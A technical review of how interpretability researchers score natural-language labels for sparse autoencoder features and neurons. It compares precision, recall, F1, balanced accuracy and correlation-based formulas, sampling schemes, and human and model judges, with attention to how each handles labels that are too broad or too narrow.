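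Even without leaks, a score depends on which examples the tester draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment. It repeated the labelling and scoring, changing one part of the process at a time, and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means the same features score well every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

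| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the labels | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label (paraphrases) | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In tests on Pythia and Apertus, drawing new examples changed the detection and simulation scores far more than changing the explainer or the wording did. For both tasks, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. The average scores were much steadier, so a steady average doesn't show that the scores for individual features are reliable.

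The new draw led to new labels as well as new test passages, so the passages may not be solely responsible for these results. The new labels were very similar in meaning to the old ones, but similarity measures could easily miss the difference between "stop" and "stop after 'don't'". Chen's results suggest that scores are steadier when the label stays the same. Chen estimated from the variation between halves of each test set that Jev's two rankings could have correlated at about 0.9 if they had differed only by sampling noise.

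The study didn't try different kinds of negatives, and its detection test compares the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Its findings still affect how to use close negatives. A comparison of two labels for the same feature should use the same passages for both, so that random sampling can't favor one. Suppose the broad label wrongly covers ten close negatives that the narrow one excludes, and the reverse never happens. If each of these errors were equally likely to come from either label, all ten would come from the same label in only about one in 500 tests.

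## Which scoring formulas penalise a broad label?

Close negatives add false positives to the test, but the scoring formula determines how much each one lowers the score. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 formulas. Their toy example of a pet neuron, which is active on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows how much the results can differ.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | F1 |
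|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Intersection over union is the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either: TP / (TP + FP + FN). If a neuron activates on exactly the pictures of pets, "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, but only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union or F1. These two formulas always rank labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2*u*/(1 + *u*), where *u* is the intersection over union.

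### Making correct labels too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the formulas on a larger scale, using neurons with a known or closely matching label and a list of the inputs each label covers. In the Extra Labels test, they made each label too broad by adding random inputs until it covered about twice as many. In the Missing Labels test, they made it too narrow by removing a random half of its inputs. A reliable formula should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a formula's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the neurons.

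They ran both tests in eight settings. Six used image models, and two used output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, where each neuron predicts one particular token. The table gives the averages for ten of the formulas. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall.

| Formula | Score fell when the label became too broad | Score fell when the label became too narrow |
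|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 99% |
| AUROC | 59% | 95% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 60% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 24% |
| Precision | 99.8% | 46% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 94% |
| Intersection over union | 99.8% | 94% |
| AUPRC | 99.5% | 96% |
| Correlation, ordinary sampling | 99.9% | 99% |

The formulas that often missed a broad label are common in label scoring. Simulation normally uses correlation with top-and-random sampling, and detection scores are often accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC. Cosine similarity was the only other formula to pass both tests, but adding the same constant to every activation made it almost useless for finding the correct label, even though this doesn't change the neuron's pattern.

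Balanced accuracy fell for an average of 54% of neurons, but this share varied widely between settings. The score fell for all neurons in the two settings with pictures of birds, where every concept appears in at least 5% of the pictures. For the two GPT-2 models, it fell for only about 10% of neurons.

The result also depends on the cutoff of 0.001. When labels became too broad on one image model, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.0001 for nearly all neurons, by more than 0.001 for 23%, and by more than 0.01 for only 4%. The drop is usually so small that a few mistakes by the scorer would hide it. F1 fell by more than 0.01 for 99% of the same neurons.

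### Why do rare features hide the error?

Suppose a feature is active in a share *b* of all passages, and its label covers all of them but is *k* times too broad. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/*k*. The false positives make up (*k* − 1)*b* of all passages, out of the 1 − *b* that are inactive, so:

loss of balanced accuracy = (*k* − 1)*b* / (2(1 − *b*))

F1 = 2 / (*k* + 1)

The first formula depends on the base rate *b*, but the second does not. A label twice as broad as the feature always has an F1 of 0.67, but the balanced accuracy it loses shrinks towards zero as the feature gets rarer. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and doubled the label's coverage.

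| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Loss of accuracy | Loss of balanced accuracy | Loss of correlation, top-and-random | Loss of correlation, ordinary | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

(Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale, the loss of 0.15 is about 0.29.)

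Most sparse autoencoder features are rarer than the neurons in the last row, so doubling what a label covers would lower balanced accuracy by less than 0.0005. The researchers did not test autoencoder features, but the calculation depends only on the base rate, so it applies to any kind of unit.

Adding random inputs only roughly imitates a broad label, because real broad labels add related inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels test with real categories for 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier. They replaced each neuron's class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific.

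| Formula | Score fell, random extra inputs | Score fell, real larger category |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0% | 65% |
| AUROC | 17% | 52% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 47% | 70% |
| F1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, ordinary | 100% | 99.6% |

The researchers call the two sets of results essentially identical. That is fair for F1, ordinary correlation and recall, but balanced accuracy did much better with real categories. Category size may explain the difference. Each class makes up 0.1% of the pictures, so by the formula above, balanced accuracy falls by more than 0.001 only if the new label is more than three times too broad. Many of the real categories probably were that broad, but balanced accuracy still missed about a third of them.

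### Which formula picks the right label?

A formula that scores a broad label below the correct one can still score some other wrong label above the correct one. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every possible pairing of a neuron with a candidate label. They measured how consistently the correct pairings outranked the incorrect ones, where 1 means that every correct pairing came out ahead. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81, precision and balanced accuracy 0.80, recall 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

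Balanced accuracy does almost as well as F1 here, probably because most of the wrong candidates were unrelated to the neuron and not just too broad. The choice of candidates can greatly change the result. On the image classifier, recall scored 0.999 when the candidates were the 1,000 original classes, but 0.08 after the researchers added broader categories and neurons for them.

In that test, the researchers knew which pictures belonged to each category. They also ran it with labels from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text matches a picture. This second version is closer to automated interpretability, where a language model decides whether a passage fits a label.

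| Formula | Exact category membership | Membership judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.70 |

When a model was the judge, F1 and ordinary correlation lost most of their advantage over AUROC, possibly because of the judge's errors. If a category makes up 0.1% of the pictures and the judge wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others, the correct label's precision falls to about half. A formula that counts precision is therefore limited by how well the judge rejects unrelated inputs.

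Another limit is that the experiment mostly uses output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may differ systematically. The Extra Labels test results are more reliable because they follow from the arithmetic of rare events.

### How much should precision count?

Scoring labels on precision alone would penalise broad labels but favour labels that are too narrow. Removing a random half of what a label covers leaves the share of correct matches about the same, so in the Missing Labels test precision fell for 46% of neurons, about as often as expected by chance. An explainer maximising precision could describe the pet neuron as responding only to dogs, or even to one breed.

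The F-beta score is a version of F1 with an adjustable balance between precision *P* and recall *R*:

F-beta = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

When β is 1, this is F1. A larger β gives recall more weight relative to precision. Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages about pets in a sample of ordinary text. The label "animals" covers all of them and 100 others. "Dogs" covers 50 of the pet passages and nothing else. "Pets" is correct, but it's unclear whether a rabbit or a horse counts as a pet, so the scorer misses 20 of the pet passages and wrongly accepts 20 others.

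| Label | Precision | Recall | β = 2 | β = 1 (F1) | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Pets | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dogs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In this example, F1 ranks the correct label, "pets", first and gives the broad and narrow labels the same score. Lowering β to 0.7 puts the broad label below the narrow one and keeps "pets" first. At 0.5, the narrow label scores higher than "pets". "Pets" ranks first for any β between about 0.58 and 1.73.

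Oikarinen and colleagues didn't include F-beta scores with other values of β, but the formula implies that they would pass both tests on ideal neurons. A label twice as broad as it should be gets a score of (1 + β²)/(2 + β²), and a label that covers only half of what it should gets (1 + β²)/(1 + 2β²). Both scores are below 1, and neither depends on the base rate.

Giving precision extra weight matters mainly for labels that are slightly too broad, because F1 already gives much broader labels a low score. For example, "text about science" has an F1 of 0.04 in ordinary text as a label for a feature that responds only to enzymes. The right β also depends on the label's purpose. Someone searching for every passage that might activate a feature can tolerate false positives, but someone using the label to infer what an active feature means needs to know that the label isn't too broad.

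### A good formula on the wrong sample

All these formulas require a sample that reflects how often the feature is active. On a balanced test set, even the formulas that passed both tests penalise a broad label only lightly. The next table extends the earlier comparison for "text about science" to more formulas. Five of the 100 random negatives again fit the label.

| Formula | Balanced test set | Ordinary text |
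|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Intersection over union | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 would therefore make almost no difference on such a test set. Oikarinen and colleagues' results for correlation show the same effect. Correlation almost always fell for a broad label under ordinary sampling, but it fell only 60% of the time when half of the inputs came from the 0.2% that activated the feature most strongly and the rest were random. They note that oversampling active inputs is acceptable if the tester corrects for it afterwards.

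#### Reweighting to the base rate

To make this correction, the tester measures how often the feature is active in a large corpus, which requires running the model under study but not the scorer. The scorer then judges a sample of active and inactive passages as usual. Before calculating precision, the tester weights each passage by how many passages of ordinary text it represents.

In the example, the base rate is 0.1%, so ordinary text has 999 inactive passages for every active one. The test set has equal numbers of both, so each false positive has to count 999 times. The five false positives then count as 4,995, and precision falls from 0.95 to 100/5,095, or about 0.02, which matches the precision in ordinary text.

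Because each negative carries so much weight, the estimate is very unstable. If the scorer had accepted one negative in 100 instead of five, the estimated precision would be 0.09, and with none it would be 1. The weighting also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of inactive passages whatever the label, even an exact label can't have an estimated precision above about 0.09.

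Sampling close negatives separately makes the estimate more stable, provided the tester knows how common they are. Suppose that in a corpus of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the "don't stop" feature, 900 others contain the word "stop" and 99,000 don't contain it. The tester draws 50 negatives from the 900 and 50 from the 99,000. The label "stop" covers all 50 from the smaller group, which represent 900 false positives, and none from the larger group. It also covers the 100 activating passages, so its estimated precision is 100/1,000, or 0.1, which is correct. The scorer reads only 100 negatives, but wrongly applying the label to one from the larger group would add 1,980 false positives to the estimate. For a label this simple, a program that checks for the word can prevent such mistakes.

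The active passages also need weights if the tester chose them by strength. But weighting can't correct a sample of only the strongest activations, because it includes no weak ones.

#### Starting from the label

The alternative is to test the feature only on text that fits the label, which measures the label's precision without requiring the base rate. Of 100 passages that fit the label "text about science", about two would activate the enzyme feature. A random sample would need about 2,000 passages to include 100 about science.

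The texts can come from a corpus or from a language model. In a corpus, a program can search for words or a scorer can pick out passages that fit the label, but it is important to check the selected passages again when the label is narrow. If the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated passages and the label fits only 0.1% of the corpus, about ten of every eleven passages it picks out will be wrong. A stronger model or a person can reread a few dozen of the selected passages, which takes much less work than checking the whole corpus.

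Texts written by a model fit the label more reliably, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when a tester counts these texts as fitting the label and every corpus text as not fitting it, some corpus texts that do fit are counted wrongly. Researchers usually choose formulas that these errors barely affect, and those formulas favor labels that are too narrow.

Label-first sampling therefore needs a separate measure of recall. To get one, the tester takes passages that activate the feature and has a scorer decide which fit the label. The tester then combines recall with precision in an F1 or F-beta score, as Huang and colleagues did with F1. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that people could make the recall judgments, since deciding whether the most activating examples fit a label measures only recall.

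### Precision and recall for token patterns

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a program builds the token patterns and measures their precision and recall. It takes a text that activates the feature and shortens it from the left, keeping the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. The "don't stop" feature would not activate on "stop" alone, so its pattern would have to keep the word before it. The program then replaces each remaining token with padding to see whether it matters, and substitutes a wildcard for any token that doesn't. It builds the label from up to 16 activations and measures recall on another 16.

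Reporting precision and recall separately shows how a label fails. The label for one feature, whose examples include "pranks" and "Prankster", has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it is accurate but incomplete. The label for another feature, which appears among strings of numbers, has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. That label is close to useless, and making it narrower or broader would not fix it.

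The researchers used the same measures to compare two types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, while ReLU autoencoders keep every feature with a positive value. When both types had the same number of features, and about as many active at once, labels for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of labels for ReLU features and at least 0.9 times the precision. F1 was higher for TopK, but precision alone would have favoured ReLU.

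They also tried a test that doesn't require choosing β. A program uses the labels to predict every feature's activity, multiplies each label's predictions by the factor that best fits the real activity, and feeds the results into GPT-2 in place of the real values. The test measures how much worse GPT-2 becomes at predicting the next token. For a feature that is either on or off, the factor is the label's precision. The label "stop" with a precision of 0.1 would therefore predict an activity of 0.1 on every "stop", which is too low on the tokens that activate the feature and too high on the others. Both errors affect the model's output, so the test counts recall as well as precision, with more weight on recall for features that are active often. Larger and sparser autoencoders did better on this test. The main limitation is that token patterns can't express a label such as "text about enzymes".

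### Separate scores for separate failures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports four separate scores for each label. Three concern what activates the feature. The fourth, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature's activity makes the model write more about the concept in the label.

| Score | Texts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Written by a language model from the label, compared with random natural text | Whether text that fits the label activates the feature more strongly |
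| Responsiveness | Natural text, chosen from the strongest and from weaker activations | Whether text that a judge says fits the label activates the feature more strongly |
| Purity | The same natural text | Whether strong activations occur only on text that fits the label |

Clarity is the label-first method. Its formula is the absolute value of 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label activates the feature more than the random text does. If the feature is inactive on all the random text and ties count half, clarity equals the share of generated texts that activate the feature, which is the label's precision on those texts. (The published formula gives no credit for ties. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to a label whose texts never activate the feature, so the software presumably handles ties differently.)

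Apart from the rescaling, clarity is one of the formulas that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, which they called inverse AUC. It fell for nearly every neuron when the label became too broad, but for only 53% of neurons when the label became too narrow. Clarity should therefore be paired with a metric that detects narrow labels, such as purity. If a feature for pets had the label "dogs", many of its strong activations would be on text about cats, and purity would fall. Purity is an average precision, but it treats the feature as a detector of the concept, so its precision corresponds to the label's recall.

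Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". Texts written from that label did not activate the feature well, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. The natural sample probably contained too few passages about leather belts or seat belts to show that the label was too broad. Another label in their examples was so broad that responsiveness and purity were low as well. Scores based on natural text can thus detect very broad labels, but they can miss a label like "belt", which applies to a small share of all text but to far more text than activates the feature.

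The same difference appears as autoencoders get larger. Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B for each set of labels.

| Labels | Features in the autoencoder | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues' own | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
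| Puri and colleagues' own | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity fell by 0.14 and 0.11 in the larger autoencoder, while purity fell by only 0.04 and 0.03. We would expect this if features became narrower but their labels did not narrow as much, and Puri and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. This is some of the best evidence that broad labels become a bigger problem as autoencoders grow. It isn't conclusive, because clarity is also low when a label is wrong or when a feature fails to respond to suitable text.

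For responsiveness and purity, the judge rates each passage as not matching the concept, partly matching it or clearly matching it, and the scores leave out the partly matching passages. This makes the scores depend less on how the judge interprets borderline cases, but it can also hide a label's vagueness, because a vague label is likely to have many of them. The middle rating is also the least reliable. GPT-4o mini, the judge in most of the experiments, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not matching and 79% of those rated as clearly matching, but only 45% of those rated as partly matching.

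### A harmonic mean without precision

*Beyond Token Scale* scores a label by the harmonic mean of recall and the true-negative rate, measured on four active and four inactive contexts of 128 tokens each. A label that matches every context, or none, gets zero.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of two formulas usually passes both of their tests if one formula detects broad labels and the other detects narrow ones. When they combined recall with AUROC, neither of which reliably detects broad labels, the combination also failed. They didn't test the combination that *Beyond Token Scale* uses, but the arithmetic is similar. If a label covers twice as many contexts as it should and the feature is active in 0.1% of contexts, the share of inactive contexts that the label excludes falls from 1 to 0.999, and the harmonic mean falls by only 0.0005.

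The paper's description of the score does not specify how to choose the inactive contexts. If they are chosen at random, a label that matches all the active contexts and 5% of inactive text would have an average score of 0.97, because it usually matches none of the four inactive ones. A label that never matches an inactive context but fails to match a quarter of the active ones would average only 0.84. If the inactive contexts resemble the active ones, the score could penalise broad labels much more, so the same score can mean very different things depending on how the researchers chose the inactive contexts.

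The instructions to the explainer may also encourage broad labels. They call for a "concise, general pattern", such as a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function. The explainer also receives only activating contexts. Asking for a general pattern is reasonable for the paper's own autoencoders, which represent whole stretches of text, but the comparison also includes ordinary autoencoders, whose features often respond to particular words. A general label might miss those words, and four random inactive contexts would rarely reveal the error.

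A sample of four texts would be much more useful if the researchers chose texts that fit the label. Suppose they collected four that fit "text about science", and only 2% of all such texts activate the enzyme feature. There is a 92% chance that none of the four would activate it, in which case the estimated precision and its harmonic mean with recall would both be zero. With four random negatives, the chance of finding even one false positive is only about 19%.

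## Do people judge broad labels more strictly than scorers do?

People can score labels too, but they don't automatically notice when a label is too broad. In the most common kind of human study, raters see inputs that strongly activate a neuron and say whether the label fits. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for labelling neurons in image models, includes such a study. Three raters per neuron looked at the ten pictures that activated it most and rated the label on a five-point scale. On average, they agreed with the labels.

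Oikarinen and colleagues show that this design measures only recall. Let *a* be 1 for an input that strongly activates the neuron and 0 for any other input. Let *c* be 1 if at least half of the raters say that the label fits the input, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label:

score = Σ*ac* / Σ*a* = TP / (TP + FN)

An input that fits the label without activating the neuron has an *a* of 0, so it adds nothing to either sum. A broader label can only change some values of *c* from 0 to 1, so it never lowers the score.

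These raters can be more lenient than a language model. If a feature responds only to the full stop in "Dr.", detection gives the label "punctuation" a low score, but a rater who sees only activating passages would have to accept the label.

Real raters may mark down a label for being too broad, even if it fits every picture. Someone who sees ten pictures of dogs with the label "animal" might give it four points out of five, because "dog" would have been more informative. A rater can notice that "animal" is needlessly general only by looking at the pictures together, though Oikarinen and colleagues regard a question about the whole group as a less precise way of asking about each picture. But if the neuron responds to all animals and its top ten pictures happen to be dogs, the rater would mark down the correct label.

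### Showing people more than the strongest examples

To measure precision, people also have to judge inputs that don't activate the neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this in a crowd study of image models. Raters saw a label with 15 pictures at a time and selected the ones it fitted. The study scored each label by the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activity, a measure that detects both overly broad and overly narrow labels.

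Having three people judge every picture in the data set would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers reduced this to $0.72 by using 90 pictures, with two raters for each. They were more likely to sample pictures that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, an image model, scored as a good match for the label. They then used weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

In a trial with clear concepts such as lizards, 13% of the raters' answers were wrong. If 100 out of 100,000 pictures showed a lizard, raters with this error rate would wrongly select about 13,000 pictures without one, so even a perfect label would look far too broad.

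The researchers therefore assumed that a label rarely fits and used Bayes' rule to update that assumption with each answer. If the starting probability is 1%, one yes raises the probability to about 6% and two raise it to about 31%. A second version used SigLIP's estimate for each picture as the starting probability.

The main study covered 200 neurons and five labelling methods. The top method, which picks the concept that best predicts a neuron's activity across its whole range, had an average correlation of 0.19. The two methods that use large language models each averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two did poorly partly because they use only the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific. The study didn't test this explanation by varying breadth separately.

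People and SigLIP ranked the methods in much the same order. The main exception was a language-model method that writes detailed labels. On one of the two image models, it ranked fourth using SigLIP's answers but second using only human answers. This could mean that people rate specific labels more generously, but its lead over the third-place method was smaller than the standard error. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may have the opposite bias, favoring simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge.

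### How well do automated scores match human ratings?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate labels for autoencoder features. For each passage, raters chose one of four answers:

| Points | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The label is not related to the text |
| 2 | The label is vaguely related to the text |
| 3 | The label is incomplete but present in the text |
| 4 | The label describes the activation of the tokens |

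The ratings covered 81 labels and 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. Paulo and colleagues averaged each label's ratings and compared the averages with five automated scores. One score, surprisal, measures whether the label helps a language model predict the words of passages that activate the feature more than the words of passages that don't. The intervals in the next table are rough estimates based on these 81 labels.

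| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

The four-point scale lets raters mark down some broad and vague labels. For a passage about enzymes, "text about science" might get two or three points. But "stop" would probably get four points for a passage with "don't stop", because it names the active token. No answer on the scale indicates that a label also covers text that doesn't activate the feature, and a rater couldn't tell this from an activating passage.

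Paulo and colleagues don't mention inactive passages when they describe the ratings. Averaging the points makes sense only if the label should fit every passage, which suggests that all the passages were activating. If so, the ratings don't directly measure precision.

The fourth answer refers to tokens, so the raters presumably saw which tokens were active. Fuzzing's scorer also sees marked tokens, which may be why fuzzing matched the human ratings best. If so, people may also overrate labels that name the right token without its context, as fuzzing does. They too might have rated the label about linking verbs highly.

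A rank correlation also can't show whether people or models are stricter. If people gave every label half the score that fuzzing gave it, the correlation would still be 1. The correlations could come mostly from the difference between labels that are roughly right and labels that are wrong, which both people and models can recognise. A study comparing strictness would need people and models to judge both a broad label and an exact label for the same feature.

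Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well in automated scoring as labels written by a person. But the inactive passages were chosen at random, so the scores would hardly have changed if the person's labels had been more specific. People may judge labels more strictly when they have clear criteria. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, where labels needed clear boundaries to pass, 38% failed.

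### Picking the passage that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, removed the label from the test. Judges read five passages of 32 tokens each, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picked the odd one out. The four had their active tokens marked, and the fifth had random tokens marked. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

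Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, averaging 10 to 20 rounds per feature. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task as the two people, and its accuracy across features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. This is higher than any correlation with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' earlier study, where the people and the scorers did different tasks. The two people also agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features with only three to five rounds each. Claude's results had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time and agreed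 less with the people.

If the label is left out, no judge can interpret it generously. A feature whose activating passages have nothing in common gets a low score, however plausible a label an explainer might have written. But the task scores the feature, so it can't show whether a particular label is accurate. Explainers might propose both "stop" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" for one feature, and its score would be the same with either label.

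High accuracy also doesn't show that the judges know exactly what activates the feature. The odd passage activates some other feature, and because each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, the two will seldom be closely related. A judge who reads four passages about enzymes and one about football can pick out the football passage just by noticing that the others are about science, so the judge's unspoken idea of the feature can be too broad as well.

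The test would be stricter if the odd passage activated a similar feature and the mark were on the word that activated it, rather than on a random word. If the odd passage were "the bus stop was empty" with a random mark on "was", the judge could identify it from the mark alone. With the mark on "stop", the judge would have to notice that "don't" or "can't" was missing.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it more or less strongly than the others. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak passages and one strong one, it was right about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Strong activations therefore often share something that weak ones lack, and raters who see only the strongest passages would miss this difference.

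### Is a broad label still useful?

How much a label's breadth matters depends on how the reader wants to use it. A reader who wants to tell features apart needs a specific label. In McCann's data, 101 features share the label "plural nouns", so someone who had only that label would have about a 1% chance of picking the right feature.

The accuracy of a broad label depends on what a reader uses it to predict. With the label "text about science" for the enzyme feature, a reader who predicts that the feature will be active on a passage about science is right about 2% of the time. If the reader instead knows that the feature is active and concludes that the text is about science, the conclusion is always right, though the label doesn't reveal that the text is about enzymes.

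Someone who wants to change a model's behavior may need a label that describes a feature's effect on the output, since narrowing the input label won't help if only the output has a simple description. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation. That effect is easy to state, but the feature is active where such words are likely to come next, and these passages have no simple description. Its input label had a detection score of only 0.6. Across the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

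#### Label scores and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* examined whether autoencoders with better label scores are also better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. A language model gave the steered text zero to two points each for containing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

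Label scores and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this means the autoencoder with the higher label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative for those with about 520 or 820, although each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders.

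The researchers then selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. Using only these features at least doubled the average steering score on all three language models. The correlation between an autoencoder's label score and the improvement in its steering score was −0.07, close to zero. The researchers conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively.

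The result doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the researchers measured improvement as a percentage of each autoencoder's earlier steering score, and an autoencoder that starts with a low score has more room to improve. Autoencoders with better labels could still steer better after the selection, even if they improved by a smaller percentage.

The study also doesn't show whether specific labels are more useful than broad ones. It compares whole autoencoders, and its label score is plain accuracy, which often fails to detect that a label is too broad. The steering test could miss this too. If amplifying the enzyme feature makes a model write about enzymes, the text is also about science, so a judge could give full marks whether the concept was "enzymes" or "science". A better test would check for side effects, such as whether suppressing a feature labelled "stop" changes what the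 model writes about bus stops.

### Should labels be short?

Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter labels are generally more useful, and they plan to include length in future scores. They already instruct the explainer to keep labels short and to summarise patterns instead of listing tokens. A short label is easier to read and compare with others, and it has less room for vague additions such as "often in a formal or descriptive tone".

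Adding a condition usually makes a label longer, so a penalty for length can favor a broad label if false positives barely lower its score. A shorter label can also be more specific, as "enzymes" is compared with "text about science". The next table subtracts 0.01 per word from the scores of two labels for the "don't stop" feature. It assumes that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't" and that none of the random negatives contains "stop".

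| Label | Words | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | After penalty | F1, ordinary text | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The penalty makes the broad label score higher than the correct one when the negatives are random. If labels are scored by F1 on ordinary text, the correct label scores so much higher that it still ranks first after a small penalty.

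Longer labels can also be more accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues compared automated scores for labels that contain one concept and labels that combine several with different weights, such as 2.7 times "dog" plus 1.5 times "cat". On one image model, the correlation for a method that uses the data set's own categories rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4. Another method's labels reached only 0.15 with 15 concepts, so length alone didn't guarantee a high score. The researchers didn't test whether people could use the longer labels, but they note that complex labels are harder to understand.

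### An experiment with broad and specific labels

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which people rate or use a broad and a specific label for the same feature, with everything else kept equal. The crowd study of image neurons comes closest because it tested five labels for each neuron, but those labels came from different methods and differed in more than breadth.

An experiment could start with 100 features. Half would be narrow, like the one for "don't stop", and half would be general, like one for plural nouns in any kind of text. Each feature would have one label that matches it, one that is too broad and one that is too narrow. The researchers would check each label by measuring its precision and recall.

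Each rater would see one of the three labels with ten passages and be told which passages activate the feature. In one version, all ten would activate it. In a second, half would be random negatives, and in a third, half would be close negatives. Raters would then score the label, and language models would score it using the same instructions and passages. The study would measure the gap between the scores of the matching label and the broad one, and test whether that gap is larger for people than for models.

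If people gave the broad label a lower score even when all the passages were activating, they would be judging how informative it is as well as whether it fits. The general features would show whether this judgment is reliable, because raters who dislike any general wording would also mark down correct labels such as "plural nouns". If the gap appeared only with close negatives and was the same for people and models, the choice of passages would matter more than the choice of judge.

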